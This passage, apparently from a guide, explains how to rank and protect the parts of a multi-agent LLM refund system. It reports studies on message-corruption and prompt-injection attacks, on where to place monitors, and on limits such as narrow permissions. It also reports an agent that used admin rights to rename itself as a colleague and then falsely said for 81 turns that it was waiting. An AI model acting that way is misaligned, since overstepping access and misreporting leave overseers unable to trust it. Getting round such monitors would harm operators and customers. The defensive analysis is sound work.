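RISC-2 is the most useful category for an operator of agents to copy, because it includes parts that nobody thought of as protection. In the refund system, the courier's tracking data would belong in RISC-2 because the check on the database agent depends on it, even though the data comes from an ordinary delivery service.

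The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), an industry body, explains how to do the sorting in its *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), where SSC stands for structures, systems and components. NRC staff accept this method as one way to comply. A part is a candidate for the significant categories if it exceeds any of three thresholds:

- a Fussell-Vesely importance above 0.005, meaning more than half a percent of the risk
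- a risk achievement worth above 2, meaning that losing the part would more than double the risk
- a risk achievement worth above 20 for the joint failure of several parts from a shared cause

The plant applies these thresholds both to the frequency of reactor core damage and to the frequency of a large early release of radioactive material. In NEI's example, a valve that fails alone has a risk achievement worth of only 1.7, meaning that its loss would less than double the risk. The valve still counts as significant because its failure modes together have a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0.011, and its joint failure with two similar valves has a risk achievement worth of 54.

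All four refund agents would easily exceed the thresholds. NEI chose its figures for plants with thousands of parts, most of which contribute very little of the risk. In a system with a few agents, the operator can learn more from how the agents rank and how far apart their importance scores are than from any fixed cut-off.

A plant cannot move a safety-related part into a low category based on the numbers alone. It also has to check that the part isn't needed as a separate layer of defence, and a panel of experts in risk analysis, operations and engineering has to agree. The panel can raise a part's category based on experience, but it cannot lower a part that ranked high in the main risk analysis. Plants must also sort whole systems rather than selected components, so that they don't overlook a function that one component serves. They must review the results at least once every two refuelling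 outages.

NEI also separately assesses fires, earthquakes, other outside hazards, shutdown periods and accidents that start inside the plant, because a combined total could hide what matters in one of them. An operator with several fault trees could likewise protect each part according to its highest importance in any tree.

The sorting can still go wrong when people take less care with a part because it contributes little to present risk. In an audit of proposed screening criteria, NRC staff found parts that contributed less than one core-damage accident per million years, although their failure would leave more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage. In some areas exposed to flooding, that chance was above 1 in 1,000, yet the criteria would have placed them in a low category. Plants could then have repaired such parts with materials whose failure rates were unknown. It would be the same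 mistake to stop checking a supervisor agent because it rarely errs, since the checks may be part of why it rarely errs.

### Failure rates that are hard to measure

NEI could draw on more than 2,700 reactor-years of operation in the United States and over 10,000 worldwide. No operator has a comparable record for an agent, and a supplier may replace the agent's underlying model within months. The figures in the refund example are invented, and it is unclear whether an operator could ever replace them with real ones.

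Testing can't show that software meets aviation's strictest reliability targets, even if engineers test many copies at once. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated that 10,000 copies of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight would run for 114 years, on average, before the first failure. Fixing faults during testing doesn't help enough, because common faults show up early and rare ones remain. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a command and control system whose average time between failures grew less than fourfold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold.

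Ordinary refunds require much less reliability than aircraft control. Butler and Finelli call a failure rate above one in 1,000 hours "low reliability", and testing can measure rates in that range. If the shop receives 40 late claims a day and the transaction agent wrongly pays one in 1,000, it fails about once every 600 hours. The shop could estimate that rate from several thousand test claims, whereas establishing a credible failure rate for an agent that controls an aircraft would take impossibly long tests.

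A clean test record still supports only a modest prediction. Littlewood and Strigini show that if engineers start with no prior knowledge of a program and it runs for a time *t*₀ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *t* without failing is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If we count claims instead of hours, an agent that has handled 3,000 test claims without a mistake has a 75% chance of handling the next 1,000 without one, a 50% chance for the next 3,000, and about a 9% chance for the next 30,000. Stronger predictions need other strong evidence, such as long experience with a very similar program.

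Even this prediction assumes that future use will resemble the test. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers cannot measure it in one environment and use the result to calculate it for another. A database agent that is reliable on tidy test records may do much worse on real customers' notes. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a new failure-free period before they can trust the program as much as they did before.

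A later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), argues that the dependability engineers can claim for software depends on the system and the evidence, and that no single numerical limit applies to all software. Engineers should also state how confident they are in the claim. Faster computers have made much longer tests practical, but the main doubt then becomes whether the answers are judged correctly. This doubt is serious for agents when another language model does the judging.

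More testing doesn't solve the problem that attackers look for weak points. Suppose the courier's tracking data has no date for parcels left with neighbours, and the policy agent lets those claims through. An attacker who finds this out can edit the delivery date on exactly those orders. The database agent is then wrong and the policy agent misses the error every time. The estimate of 0.005, or 5 claims in 1,000, was correct for accidental errors, but this attack works on every claim the attacker makes.

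### Working without exact rates

An operator can use the tree without adding numbers. The cut sets alone show that the transaction agent and the supervisor can each cause a wrong refund, while the database agent can do so only if another part also fails. They also list the combinations of parts an attacker would have to compromise. Similarly, NEI tells nuclear plants that lack a full probabilistic model of fires to treat as significant every function that helps control any fire scenario they have not ruled out. This places more equipment in the significant categories than a full model would, which is reasonable when a plant knows less about its risks. But the tree's structure alone does not show that joint failures of the database and policy agents cause most of the wrong refunds in the example.

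Another approach is to assume that a part is already compromised and calculate the resulting risk. This risk is 1 for the transaction agent or the supervisor, 0.103 for the database agent and 0.053 for the policy agent. Risk achievement worth ranks the parts in the same order, because it divides each of these figures by the present risk. The operator doesn't need to know how often the part itself fails, but still needs rates for the parts that might catch the failure.

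For attacks, the operator should assume that every part one outsider could influence fails at once. If customers can edit both the delivery date and the tracking number, one customer can defeat the database agent and the policy agent together, and the risk for that customer's claims rises to 1. The operator can find which parts to group this way in the inventory's column for outside reach. Of the available approaches, this one fits attackers best because it doesn't require their choices to have a stable frequency.

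For ordinary errors, the operator can use ranges instead of single figures. In NEI's method, analysts rerun the model with human error probabilities at the high and low ends of their plausible ranges, do the same for shared failures, and check whether any part becomes significant. The table shows this kind of test for the refund system, with the transaction agent kept at 0.001 and the supervisor at 0.002.

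| Database agent wrong | Policy agent misses it | Total risk | Fussell-Vesely, database agent | Fussell-Vesely, supervisor | Risk achievement worth, database agent | Risk achievement worth, supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0035 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 15 | 286 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 13 | 125 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.063 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 5 | 16 |

The supervisor has a higher risk achievement worth than the database agent throughout the range, so the operator can decide to guard the supervisor without knowing the rates precisely. Their order by Fussell-Vesely importance changes within the range, so the operator should test the existing database agent on a few hundred real records before spending much on a better one. That would be enough to distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 20%.

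### A study that puts ranges into the calculation

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applied ranges of this kind to a real multi-agent system that finds the official hazard statements for a chemical, such as a warning that it is flammable. One agent locates the substance's page on the European Chemicals Agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the images and lists the hazard codes. The researchers asked whether replacing the third agent with three different models that vote would make the answers more reliable.

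The researchers tested GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B on saved pages for nine substances, ten times each. An answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the codes in the official record. They divided the substances into those with one hazard statement and those with several, and assumed that 80% of future requests would concern the second, harder group.

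To get from test results to a failure rate, a statistician usually begins with one assumption about plausible rates and updates it with the data. With few tests, the answer depends heavily on that starting assumption. The researchers instead used 32 combinations of settings for it and kept the lowest and highest average failure rates that came out. They then entered these ranges in a Bayesian network, a diagram that calculates the probability of an effect from the probabilities of its causes. The network worked much like a fault tree. The vote failed if at least two models failed or if the program that counts the votes failed:

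system failure = *v* + (1 − *v*) × *A*

Here *v* is the probability that the vote counter fails, which the researchers set at 0.001, and *A* is the probability that at least two models fail. The system fails at least as often as the vote counter does, however good the models are.

| Arrangement | Failed runs | Range for the failure rate | Range if each substance counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini alone | 0 of 90 | 0.05–3.6% | 0.4–33.5% |
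| Gemini 2.5 Flash alone | 7 of 87 | 8.2–12.6% | 11.9–41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 30 of 90 | 33.9–37.7% | 32.7–56.4% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% | 4.8–40.7% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 1 of 90 | 1.2–5.0% | 0.4–32.2% |

On the first set of ranges, voting was much better than the weakest model but not clearly better than the best one. If the vote counter failed on 5% of requests, voting's range would rise to 8.3–10.8%, and most of its advantage over Gemini alone would disappear.

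The ranges in the last column are more reliable. The first set treats ten runs on the same substance as ten separate pieces of evidence, but all seven of Gemini's failures came from one substance. When the researchers counted each substance once, the range for the vote became nearly 14 times as wide. An operator who learned that a system fails on 5% to 41% of requests would know that it needs more testing, but could hardly use that range to choose between designs. Tunctürk and colleagues acknowledge that nine substances are too few to distinguish the vote's performance from the best model's.

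The calculation did show that testing the models on more substances would help more than collecting usage records. When the researchers let the share of easy requests vary between 5% and 35% instead of fixing it at 20%, the first range for the vote widened only from 2.6 to 3.8 percentage points, so uncertainty about the models contributed more than uncertainty about the mix of requests.

Tunctürk and colleagues did not calculate importance measures, but their test counts are enough to do so. On substances with several hazard statements, GPT-5 mini never failed, Gemini failed in about 10% of runs and Qwen in about 43%. If the models fail independently and the vote fails whenever any two of them do, it fails about 4% of the time, always because Gemini and Qwen fail together. GPT-5 mini therefore has a Fussell-Vesely importance of 0, and the other two have 1. Risk achievement worth is highest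 for GPT-5 mini, at 11, compared with 10 for Gemini and 2 for Qwen. An operator who looked only at where failures come from would stop watching GPT-5 mini, the best model, although the vote's failure rate would rise from about 4% to 49% if that model always failed.

The experiment covers only accidents, and it gave all three models the correct page. If the first agent had found the page for the wrong substance, the models could have read it correctly and agreed on the wrong codes. The substances' classifications are also public, so the models may have recalled some answers from training instead of reading them from the page.

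The vote's only observed failure came from a path that the network did not include. A server error removed Gemini's answer, so the system would keep a code only if both remaining models reported it. One of them left out a code, and the system lost it. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that models like this network usually follow the designer's plan and so miss failures that depart from it. An operator should therefore add every unexpected failure to the tree as a new path and recalculate. The tree should also include, from the start, what the system does when an agent doesn't answer.

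## Ranking message channels by testing the working system

To use a fault tree fully, an operator has to estimate how often each part fails. This is especially hard for messages between agents, because nobody knows how often a report will be false or how the agent reading it will respond. But the operator can interfere with the messages in a test copy of the system and count how many decisions change.

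In June 2026, Li and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin–Madison published MESA, a method based on this idea. It ranks a system's channels by how likely a corrupted message on each one is to change the final decision. It uses only a diagram of the channels and test runs on ordinary tasks, so it doesn't need a record of attacks, which few operators have. An operator who can monitor only some of the channels can use the ranking to decide where to start.

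### How the ranking works

The operator first draws the agents, with an arrow from sender to receiver for every channel in use. The drawing alone gives six features of each channel. The last two features in the table come from tests on ordinary tasks.

| | Feature | How to calculate it | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Betweenness | For each pair of agents, the share of the shortest routes between them that use the channel, added up over all pairs | Raises it |
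| 2 | Bottleneck | 1 if there is no other route from sender to receiver; otherwise 1 − 1/*L*, where *L* is the length of the shortest other route | Raises it |
| 3 | Bridge | 1 if there is no other route, 0 if there is | Raises it |
| 4 | Endpoint connections | Channels at the better-connected end, divided by the number of other agents | Lowers it |
| 5 | Sender's reach | The sender's outgoing channels, divided by the number of other agents | Lowers it |
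| 6 | Receiver's sources | The receiver's incoming channels, divided by the number of other agents | Lowers it |
| 7 | Removal loss | Accuracy of the intact system minus accuracy without the channel | Raises it |
| 8 | Blanking loss | Accuracy of the intact system minus accuracy with the channel's messages blanked | Raises it |

The first three features measure how much communication depends on the channel. The next three lower the score because well-connected agents have more information to compare a false message with.

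To blank a channel, the operator replaces each message with one that suits the sender's role but contains no information, such as "I have looked into the order." Blanking a channel can have a different effect from removing it. A supervisor that gets no report from the database agent may refuse the claim, while one that gets a polite but empty report may take it as confirmation and approve. Removal shows whether the system can work without the channel, while blanking is a way to test whether the receiver depends on what the messages contain.

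The eight features have different units, so MESA replaces each value with its rank among the system's channels, scaled from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If *r*₁ to *r*₈ are a channel's ranks on the eight features, its score is

score = (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + *r*₃ − *r*₄ − *r*₅ − *r*₆ + *r*₇ + *r*₈) / 8

All the features have equal weight because finding better weights would require data on attacks.

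### Scoring a chain by hand

Suppose a simpler refund system has four agents in a chain. The customer-facing agent sends the claim to the database agent. The database agent adds the delivery date and reports to the supervisor, which instructs the transaction agent. The intact system decides 19 of 20 test claims correctly.

In a chain this short, five of the six graph features are the same for every channel. Tied channels share the average rank, 0.5, so these five features add 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 to each sum. Only betweenness differs, because the four agents form six pairs that a message can travel between, and the middle channel is on the route for four of them while each end channel is on the route for three. The table adds invented results for the two tests, with ranks in brackets.

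| Channel | Betweenness | Accuracy without the channel | Accuracy with blank messages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-facing agent to database agent | 3 (0.25) | 60% (0) | 70% (0) | −0.03 |
| Database agent to supervisor | 4 (1) | 50% (0.5) | 45% (1) | 0.25 |
| Supervisor to transaction agent | 3 (0.25) | 45% (1) | 55% (0.5) | 0.16 |

For the middle channel, the calculation is (1 + 0.5 + 1 − 0.5) / 8 = 0.25. The operator should therefore monitor the database agent's reports first.

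The inventory gave the channel from the supervisor to the transaction agent the top grade, but MESA ranks that channel second because it counts wrong decisions without weighting them by severity. An operator can correct for this by using MESA only to choose between channels of the same grade.

The five-agent refund system is arranged as a hub, so its channels all tie on the graph features. Each of the eight channels connects the supervisor to one other agent, has no alternative route, and lies on the routes for four pairs of agents. A channel into the supervisor has a receiver with four sources and a sender with one outgoing channel. A channel out of the supervisor has a receiver with one source and a sender with four outgoing channels, so the fifth and sixth features cancel out. The two tests alone therefore determine the order of the channels. The same is true in a ring or a full mesh,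 where every channel has the same position.

For a hub, the operator therefore has to run the tests on every channel. With 20 claims, that takes 340 runs, 20 of the intact system and 320 with a channel removed or blanked. This is practical for most systems of this size. A mesh of five agents would need 820 runs.

### How well the ranking predicts attacks

Li and colleagues tested MESA on eight topologies: a hub, a chain, a ring, a mesh, a hierarchy, a hierarchy with extra channels between teams, and two kinds of random network. They used three kinds of task. In customer service, the agents decided 20 cases, and each agent saw only the facts its role required. In software engineering, agents with different roles worked on 50 programming problems that they could all read. In debate, identical agents discussed 75 questions in mathematics and common sense. Li and colleagues ran the whole system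 about 240,000 times, using five open-weight models.

The researchers tested how dangerous the channels were by attacking them one at a time. A language model intercepted every message on the chosen channel and rewrote it to support a wrong outcome, while keeping the sender's apparent role and format. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct result into an incorrect one. MESA ranked the channels without using these results, so the researchers could check its ranking against them.

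In customer service, the average attack success rate ranged from about 35% in the chain to 10% in the mesh. Within each topology, a few channels accounted for much of the damage. The most damaging 20% of channels carried 59% of the successful attacks, so an operator can gain a lot by choosing the right channels to monitor and secure.

Li and colleagues then compared ways of choosing 10% of the channels to watch. They measured coverage, the share of successful attacks that fall on watched channels. MESA's choice covered 33.9%, compared with 15.5% for a random choice and 39.6% for a ranking made with hindsight from the attack results. MESA achieved about three quarters of the hindsight ranking's improvement over a random choice.

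Watching a random 10% of channels covers more than 10% of attacks because the number of watched channels is rounded up. In a chain with four channels, the operator watches one, or a quarter. Across the six topologies other than the random networks, rounding up brings the average to about 15%. An earlier version of the paper gave 10% for random choice and about 58% for hindsight, and concluded that MESA did three times as well as chance. In the revised figures, MESA does slightly more than twice as well.

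In the earlier version, the six graph features alone covered 19% of successful attacks, compared with 33% when the two features from testing were added. When the budget was small, testing only the fifth of channels with the highest graph scores worked nearly as well as testing every channel, and cost a fifth as much. This shortcut makes sense for a hierarchy, but in a hub, where the graph scores tie, it would amount to testing channels picked at random.

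Attacking several channels at once also tests the ranking. In customer service, corrupting the two highest-scoring channels succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 35% for two random channels and about 26% for the two lowest-scoring ones. The ranking identifies important channels, but an attacker with a diagram of the system can use it too, and an attacker who knows which channels are protected can attack the others.

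How well the ranking works depends on the model and the task. The next table shows the rank correlation between MESA's scores and the measured attack success rates. The correlation is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

| Model | Customer service | Software engineering | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.61 | −0.77 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.03 |
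| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.43 | 0.65 | – |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 4 26B | −0.22 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.39 | 0.56 | −0.03 |

With Gemma 4 26B in customer service, the correlation was slightly negative and could have been due to chance, so the operator would have done about as well by choosing channels at random. The operator could not have learned this in advance from the drawing or the tests. An operator who relies on the ranking should therefore attack a few channels near the top and a few near the bottom in a test copy of the system, and check that attacks on the top ones do more damage.

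### What a real detector caught

Coverage measures what a perfect monitor could stop. Li and colleagues also tested a real detector. When they placed it on 20% of the channels, it prevented 32.2% of attacks, and accuracy was 93.3%. Placing it on every channel required many more calls but prevented only 34.0% of attacks, and accuracy was lower, at 90.9%.

These results favour watching fewer channels, at least with this detector. The lower accuracy probably comes from false alarms, since each extra watched channel is another place where the detector can wrongly block a message. If the same gap appeared on ordinary claims, watching every channel would add about 24 wrong decisions per 1,000 claims. If 10 of those claims were attacks, it would prevent on average 0.2 more of them.

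However, the two prevention rates are closer than the earlier results would suggest. The most damaging fifth of the channels carried only 59% of successful attacks, so a detector that worked equally well on every channel should have prevented about 20% of attacks by monitoring that fifth, rather than 32%. The detector may have worked better on those channels, or the result may be partly chance. The detector test used only two small models, compared with three for the comparison of rankings, and its margins of error are wide. It would be risky to leave the other four fifths of the channels unmonitored on the basis of this test.

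About two thirds of attacks succeeded even with the detector on every channel. Ranking the channels can't reduce that share, because monitoring only some of them can at best come close to the result of monitoring them all. If the monitored channels carry 60% of the successful attacks and the detector catches 34% of those, it prevents about 20% overall. Choosing channels that carry 80% would raise this to 27%. Keeping the original channels but using a detector that catches 70% would raise it to 42%.

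An operator should therefore measure how well the detector works before spending much effort on where to put it. Improving the detector doesn't always require a larger model. *AgentSoV* (2026), a paper on choosing where to take measurements in a multi-agent system, cites tests in which the way a monitor collected its observations could matter more than the strength of its model. A monitor checking for a false delivery date, for example, would benefit more from access to the courier's record than from a stronger model.

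### Channels that attackers can reach

In the main experiments, the attacker could corrupt any channel, so the results measure each channel's criticality but not its exposure. To add exposure, Li and colleagues sorted the channels into four tiers by how hard it is to influence the sender. From easiest to hardest to influence, the senders are the customer-facing agent, the database agent, the policy agent, and, together in the last tier, the supervisor and the transaction agent, whose channels count as internal.

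In the ring, the internal channels did by far the most damage. Among the channels that outsiders can influence more easily, the database agent's were often more dangerous than the customer-facing agent's, because the other agents trusted the database agent's reports more. The shop's web form for editing orders may therefore be a more dangerous entry point than its chat window, although the chat window gets more hostile text.

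As before, an operator can weigh the damage a corrupted channel does against how easily attackers can reach it. Suppose corrupting an internal channel changes 70% of decisions and corrupting a database channel changes 14%. The database channel then causes more wrong decisions overall if attackers corrupt it more than five times as often as the internal one, which is likely in many systems.

Li and colleagues also tested a defence limited to reachable channels. The attacker corrupted one reachable channel for each task, and the operator protected only the reachable channel with the highest MESA score. The attack success rate fell from 16.3% to 10.4% in the hub and from about 5% to 3% in the chain. It did not visibly change in the other four topologies, where attacks on reachable channels succeeded only 4% to 9% of the time even without protection, so protecting one channel could not lower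 the rate much.

In a hub like the refund system, these tests support watching the reachable channels first if the operator worries mainly about outsiders. The scores for all channels are the better guide for catching the agents' own errors and misbehaviour.

### Why good connections lower one risk and raise another

MESA lowers a channel's score when the agents at its ends are well connected, yet Abedini et al. and Passaro et al. found that the best-connected agents are the most useful for an attacker to control. These findings are compatible because the attacks differ. In the MESA experiments, the attacker corrupts one channel, and the receiver can compare that channel's messages with what other agents report. In the other two studies, the attacker is an agent that sends the same falsehood to all its neighbours and repeats it throughout the discussion.

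The opinion model used by Abedini and colleagues accounts for both results. In the earlier example, each agent's final opinion is 40% its own starting opinion and 60% what it hears, with equal attention to every neighbour. A hub with five leaves therefore gives each leaf a weight of 12%. If an attacker corrupts one leaf's channel to the hub, the remaining 88% of the hub's final opinion still comes from its own starting opinion and the other four leaves. But each leaf hears only the hub, so a compromised hub supplies 60% of the final opinion of all five leaves.

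Hubs also communicate more often. In the very uneven network that Passaro and colleagues simulated, the best-connected 2.5% of agents took part in about 12.6 times as many exchanges as the least-connected half. Hubs usually settled on a shared word a little earlier than other agents. When the researchers reshuffled every agent's neighbours before each exchange but kept its number of connections the same, the hubs' lead late in the process barely changed. The lead therefore came from the number of exchanges rather than lasting ties with particular neighbours. This part of the experiment measured how agents reach agreement without an attacker, so it supports the explanation only indirectly.

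The comparison also shows that MESA's formula can underrate a channel that is the receiver's only source. The formula lowers a channel's score when the sender has many outgoing channels, on the assumption that corrupting one then matters less to the sender's overall contribution. In the refund system, the transaction agent receives messages only from the supervisor, so it cannot check an instruction against another source, however many other channels the supervisor has. The tests should detect this dependence, which is another reason not to rank a hub's channels from the drawing alone.

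An operator therefore needs two kinds of protection for a hub. Securing the supervisor's model, instructions and permissions guards against an attacker who takes it over and can then message every agent. Message monitors belong on channels whose receivers have no other source for the information. In the refund system, these include the channels carrying the database agent's reports and the supervisor's payment instructions. An agent may still need protection even if each of its channels has a low MESA score, because an attacker who controls the agent controls all of its outgoing channels at once.

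The mesh resisted a single corrupted channel well, but this does not show that adding channels makes a system safer in general. *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) found that the safest topology depends on the task when the danger is a harmful request rather than a false message. On a set of tasks in which agents used a web browser, the mesh carried out fewer harmful tasks than a chain, a star or a single agent. On another set, in which agents operated a computer, the mesh carried out 13.6% of the harmful tasks, compared with 9.1% for the star and 4.5% for a single agent.

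### Where the method stops working

MESA helps least when all agents hold the same information. In debate, every agent had the question and could work out the answer, so no channel carried a fact that the receiver lacked. Attacks on a single channel succeeded at most 7% of the time on average, and MESA's scores did not consistently predict which attacks succeeded. With Llama 3.1 8B, MESA's ranking of the channels was nearly the reverse of their ranking by attack success.

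The features contained some useful information even in debate. When Li and colleagues fitted the weights to the attack results afterwards, the average correlation in debate rose from −0.03 to 0.56, compared with 0.67 in customer service and 0.74 in software engineering. Fitting to known results inflates the correlation, so the fitted correlations are upper limits. They still suggest that the formula's fixed plus and minus signs are wrong for some debating teams, and an operator without attack data can't tell which teams those are.

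Random networks were also difficult, with an average correlation of 0.19. Real workflows usually have more structure, because people design them with supervisors, specialists and fixed handovers. Which channels are dangerous also seems to depend more on the workflow than on the software that runs it. Li and colleagues rebuilt the customer-service system in LangGraph, a popular framework for agent workflows, and compared how often attacks succeeded on each channel in the two versions. The correlation was 0.71 with one model and 0.86 with the other, excluding the mesh, where almost no attack succeeded in either version.

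The choice of models is a larger limitation. The biggest had 27 billion parameters, and companies often build agents on much more capable models. A stronger supervisor might notice contradictions that these models missed, which could change both the success rates and the order of the channels. Within each run, all the agents used the same model, so the results don't show what happens when a cheap worker reports to an expensive orchestrator, which caused many errors in the forged-file experiments.

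Some of the measurements rest on few cases. The customer-service set had only 20, and the researchers counted attacks only on cases that the intact system decided correctly. With Llama 3.1 8B in the hierarchy, there were eight such cases, so each successful attack raised a channel's rate by 12.5 percentage points. An operator with hundreds of past claims can rank channels more precisely.

MESA also covers only messages between agents. The experiments left out tools, shared memory and stolen credentials, and gave each agent its facts as text in its instructions. In a real refund system, a false rule in the rule store would pass through the policy agent's channel, so a monitor there might catch the effect. But someone who stole the payment credential could take money without sending a message on any channel.

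Finally, the method assumes that the channels stay the same while the system runs. If agents create other agents or choose whom to hand a task to, the ranking can be out of date before the task ends. *BRA-Audit* (2026) instead draws the graph as the work proceeds, with a point for each output and an arrow wherever one output feeds into another. It places a fixed number of checks where they most reduce the total amount of unchecked information. This suits changing workflows better than a fixed list of channels, but the operator has to run the placement method during the task and protect it like the system's other shared parts.

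*AgentSoV* instead chooses measuring points to trace faults. It picks a limited set of stages whose readings distinguish as many sources of a fault as possible. These may not be the best places to stop a fault. In the refund system, comparing the order record with the database agent's report would show whether the record or the agent was wrong. A check on the supervisor's payment instruction could stop the payment without revealing where the false date came from.

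## Separating and duplicating parts

In the MESA experiments, a detector on every channel stopped only about a third of attacks. An operator can often do better by changing the system so that a compromise causes less harm. For example, the database agent in the refund system can change customers' records as well as read them. Suppose compromises of this agent would cause $9,000 of losses a year from false changes. A monitor that prevents a third of those losses leaves $6,000. If the operator removes the agent's write permission, the loss from false changes falls to zero, however the attacker words the request.

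Removing a permission also avoids a monitor's running costs and false alarms. A few lines of ordinary code can refuse every write without reading the agent's reasons.

Removing one permission can also defeat several kinds of attack. Matsuoka describes three ways a hidden instruction could reach many agents: someone plants it before the model's release, someone writes it into memory later, or agents pass it to each other. Each route needs a different detector, but the attack does damage only if it reaches an agent with the authority to act. This argument comes from analysing a scenario that nobody has yet observed in full.

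Narrow permissions also limit the harm an agent can do when no attacker is involved. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Without administrator rights, the agent might still have failed at its task, but it could not have changed the company's user directory.

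The operator can't remove permissions that the work requires. The transaction agent has to pay refunds, so it still needs limits and monitoring. Restructuring changes how much harm each part can do, so the operator should restructure first, then grade the parts again and decide what to monitor.

### Partitions and zones

One computer on an airliner may run both a critical flight function and a maintenance log. If the log's software could interfere with the flight function, DO-178C would require developers to build both to the higher integrity level. Partitioning avoids this extra work. The operating system gives each program its own memory and a fixed share of processor time, so a fault in the log can't overwrite flight data or delay a calculation. The partitioning software must meet the highest level required of any program it protects.

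The same principle lets an operator spend little effort on monitoring and securing the survey tool, as long as it cannot reach the payment credential. Aviation's partitions protect memory and timing, but they do not ensure that a permitted message is true. In the headphones case, the database agent interferes with nothing and sends the false date over the proper channel. The operator therefore has to restrict what agents' messages can contain as well as who can send them.

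IEC 62443, a series of security standards for industrial control systems, comes closer to this. Engineers group equipment with similar security needs into zones and allow communication between zones only through controlled routes called conduits. Each zone's target security level depends on the threat it must withstand, from casual or accidental misuse at level 1 to skilled, well-funded and highly motivated attackers at level 4. The table shows how an operator might divide the refund system.

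| Zone | Parts | What may enter | What may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Customer-facing agent | Customers' messages, a decision code | Replies to the customer, an order number and a type of request |
| Records | Database agent, policy agent, rule store | An order number and a type of request | A delivery date, a price and a rule number |
| Decision | Supervisor | The order number, request type, date, price and rule number | A decision code, an order number and an amount |
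| Payment | Transaction agent, payment credential | An order number and an amount | A payment to the original card |

Ordinary code at each conduit rejects anything that doesn't fit the expected format, which keeps out instructions but not false dates.

This design makes the system less flexible. If a customer explains that her parcel arrived while she was in hospital, the supervisor will never see the explanation, so the customer-facing agent would have to mark such claims as unusual and send them to a person. For the remaining claims, the supervisor has so little to interpret that ordinary code could probably make the decision.

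### Narrower permissions for agents

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of removing tools in *AgentDojo*, a set of office, travel and banking tasks with planted prompt injections. Before reading any outside text, the agent chose the tools its task required and lost access to the rest. With GPT-4o, this cut the attack success rate from about 58% to about 7% and did not reduce the number of ordinary tasks completed. A detector for injected text cut the rate to about 8%, but the agent completed only 41% of ordinary tasks, down from 69%.

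On these figures, narrow permissions look better than that particular detector, but GPT-4o is an old model, and each test involved a single agent. Removing tools also fails when the task's own tools are enough for the attack, as they were in 17% of the test cases. A transaction agent would have this problem, because it needs the payment tool that an attacker wants it to use.

A stricter design separates the model that plans from the model that reads untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, CaMeL. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts information from outside text but cannot call tools. Ordinary code runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks forbidden combinations, such as sending a private file to an address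 found in a stranger's email. CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% without the defence. Many operators could reasonably accept this drop, but CaMeL only controls where data can go. It does not check whether the data itself, such as a delivery date, is correct.

The programmer Simon Willison calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out the "lethal trifecta", because injected instructions can then make an agent leak the data. The usual advice is that no agent should have all three. In the refund system, no single agent does, but the system as a whole does. The database agent reads private records and text that customers can edit, and the customer-facing agent writes to customers. Dividing these abilities between two agents gives little protection if messages can carry free text from one to the other, so the operator has to apply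 the rule to the whole path. With the zones above, only a decision code returns to the customer-facing agent, and software can add details from that customer's own order.

Entries in shared memory need to be checked when an agent writes them. Code can label each entry with its source and prevent agents from changing the label. The earlier note about an exemption from the 30-day limit would then appear as the customer's claim until a staff member confirmed it. True notes would also have to wait for confirmation. Jing and colleagues suggest that dividing memory and separating privileges may be more durable than filtering prompts. This is plausible, but they report no measured effects for these designs.

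### Permissions that shrink as trust falls

An operator could also reduce an agent's permissions when its record gets worse. In the scheme of Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, the system regularly checks each agent and counts a failed check more heavily than a passed one. If an agent passes a share *ρ* of its checks, its trust score settles at

trust = *ρ* / (*ρ* + *ω*(1 − *ρ*))

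where *ω* is the weight of a failure relative to a pass. With a weight of 3, an agent that passes 90% of its checks gets a score of 0.75, and one that passes 30% gets about 0.13. Old results gradually fade. If their weight falls by a tenth with every new check, two failures in a row take an agent from 0.75 to about 0.47.

The scheme gives each agent five scores, including one for the reliability of its statements and one for cooperative behavior. A low reliability score reduces the others, so an agent can't keep its permissions just by being cooperative. Each permission has a threshold that depends on its risk, and an agent loses the permission as soon as its combined score falls below that threshold.

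High thresholds exclude many useful agents, since an agent needs to pass more than 96% of its checks to score 0.9. Nipu and colleagues tested the scheme only in a numerical simulation, where it withdrew a compromised agent's permissions within a few interactions. Their proof assumes that the checks reveal whether the agent's statements are reliable. In the refund system, a check that could score the database agent's delivery dates could usually block the false date directly, which would be simpler. The scheme makes more sense when the operator has the resources to check only a sample of statements. Even then, as with the trust scores that Abedini and colleagues tested, an attacker can behave well at first, and a single large payment may do the damage before any score falls.

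### Why two checks can be much better than one

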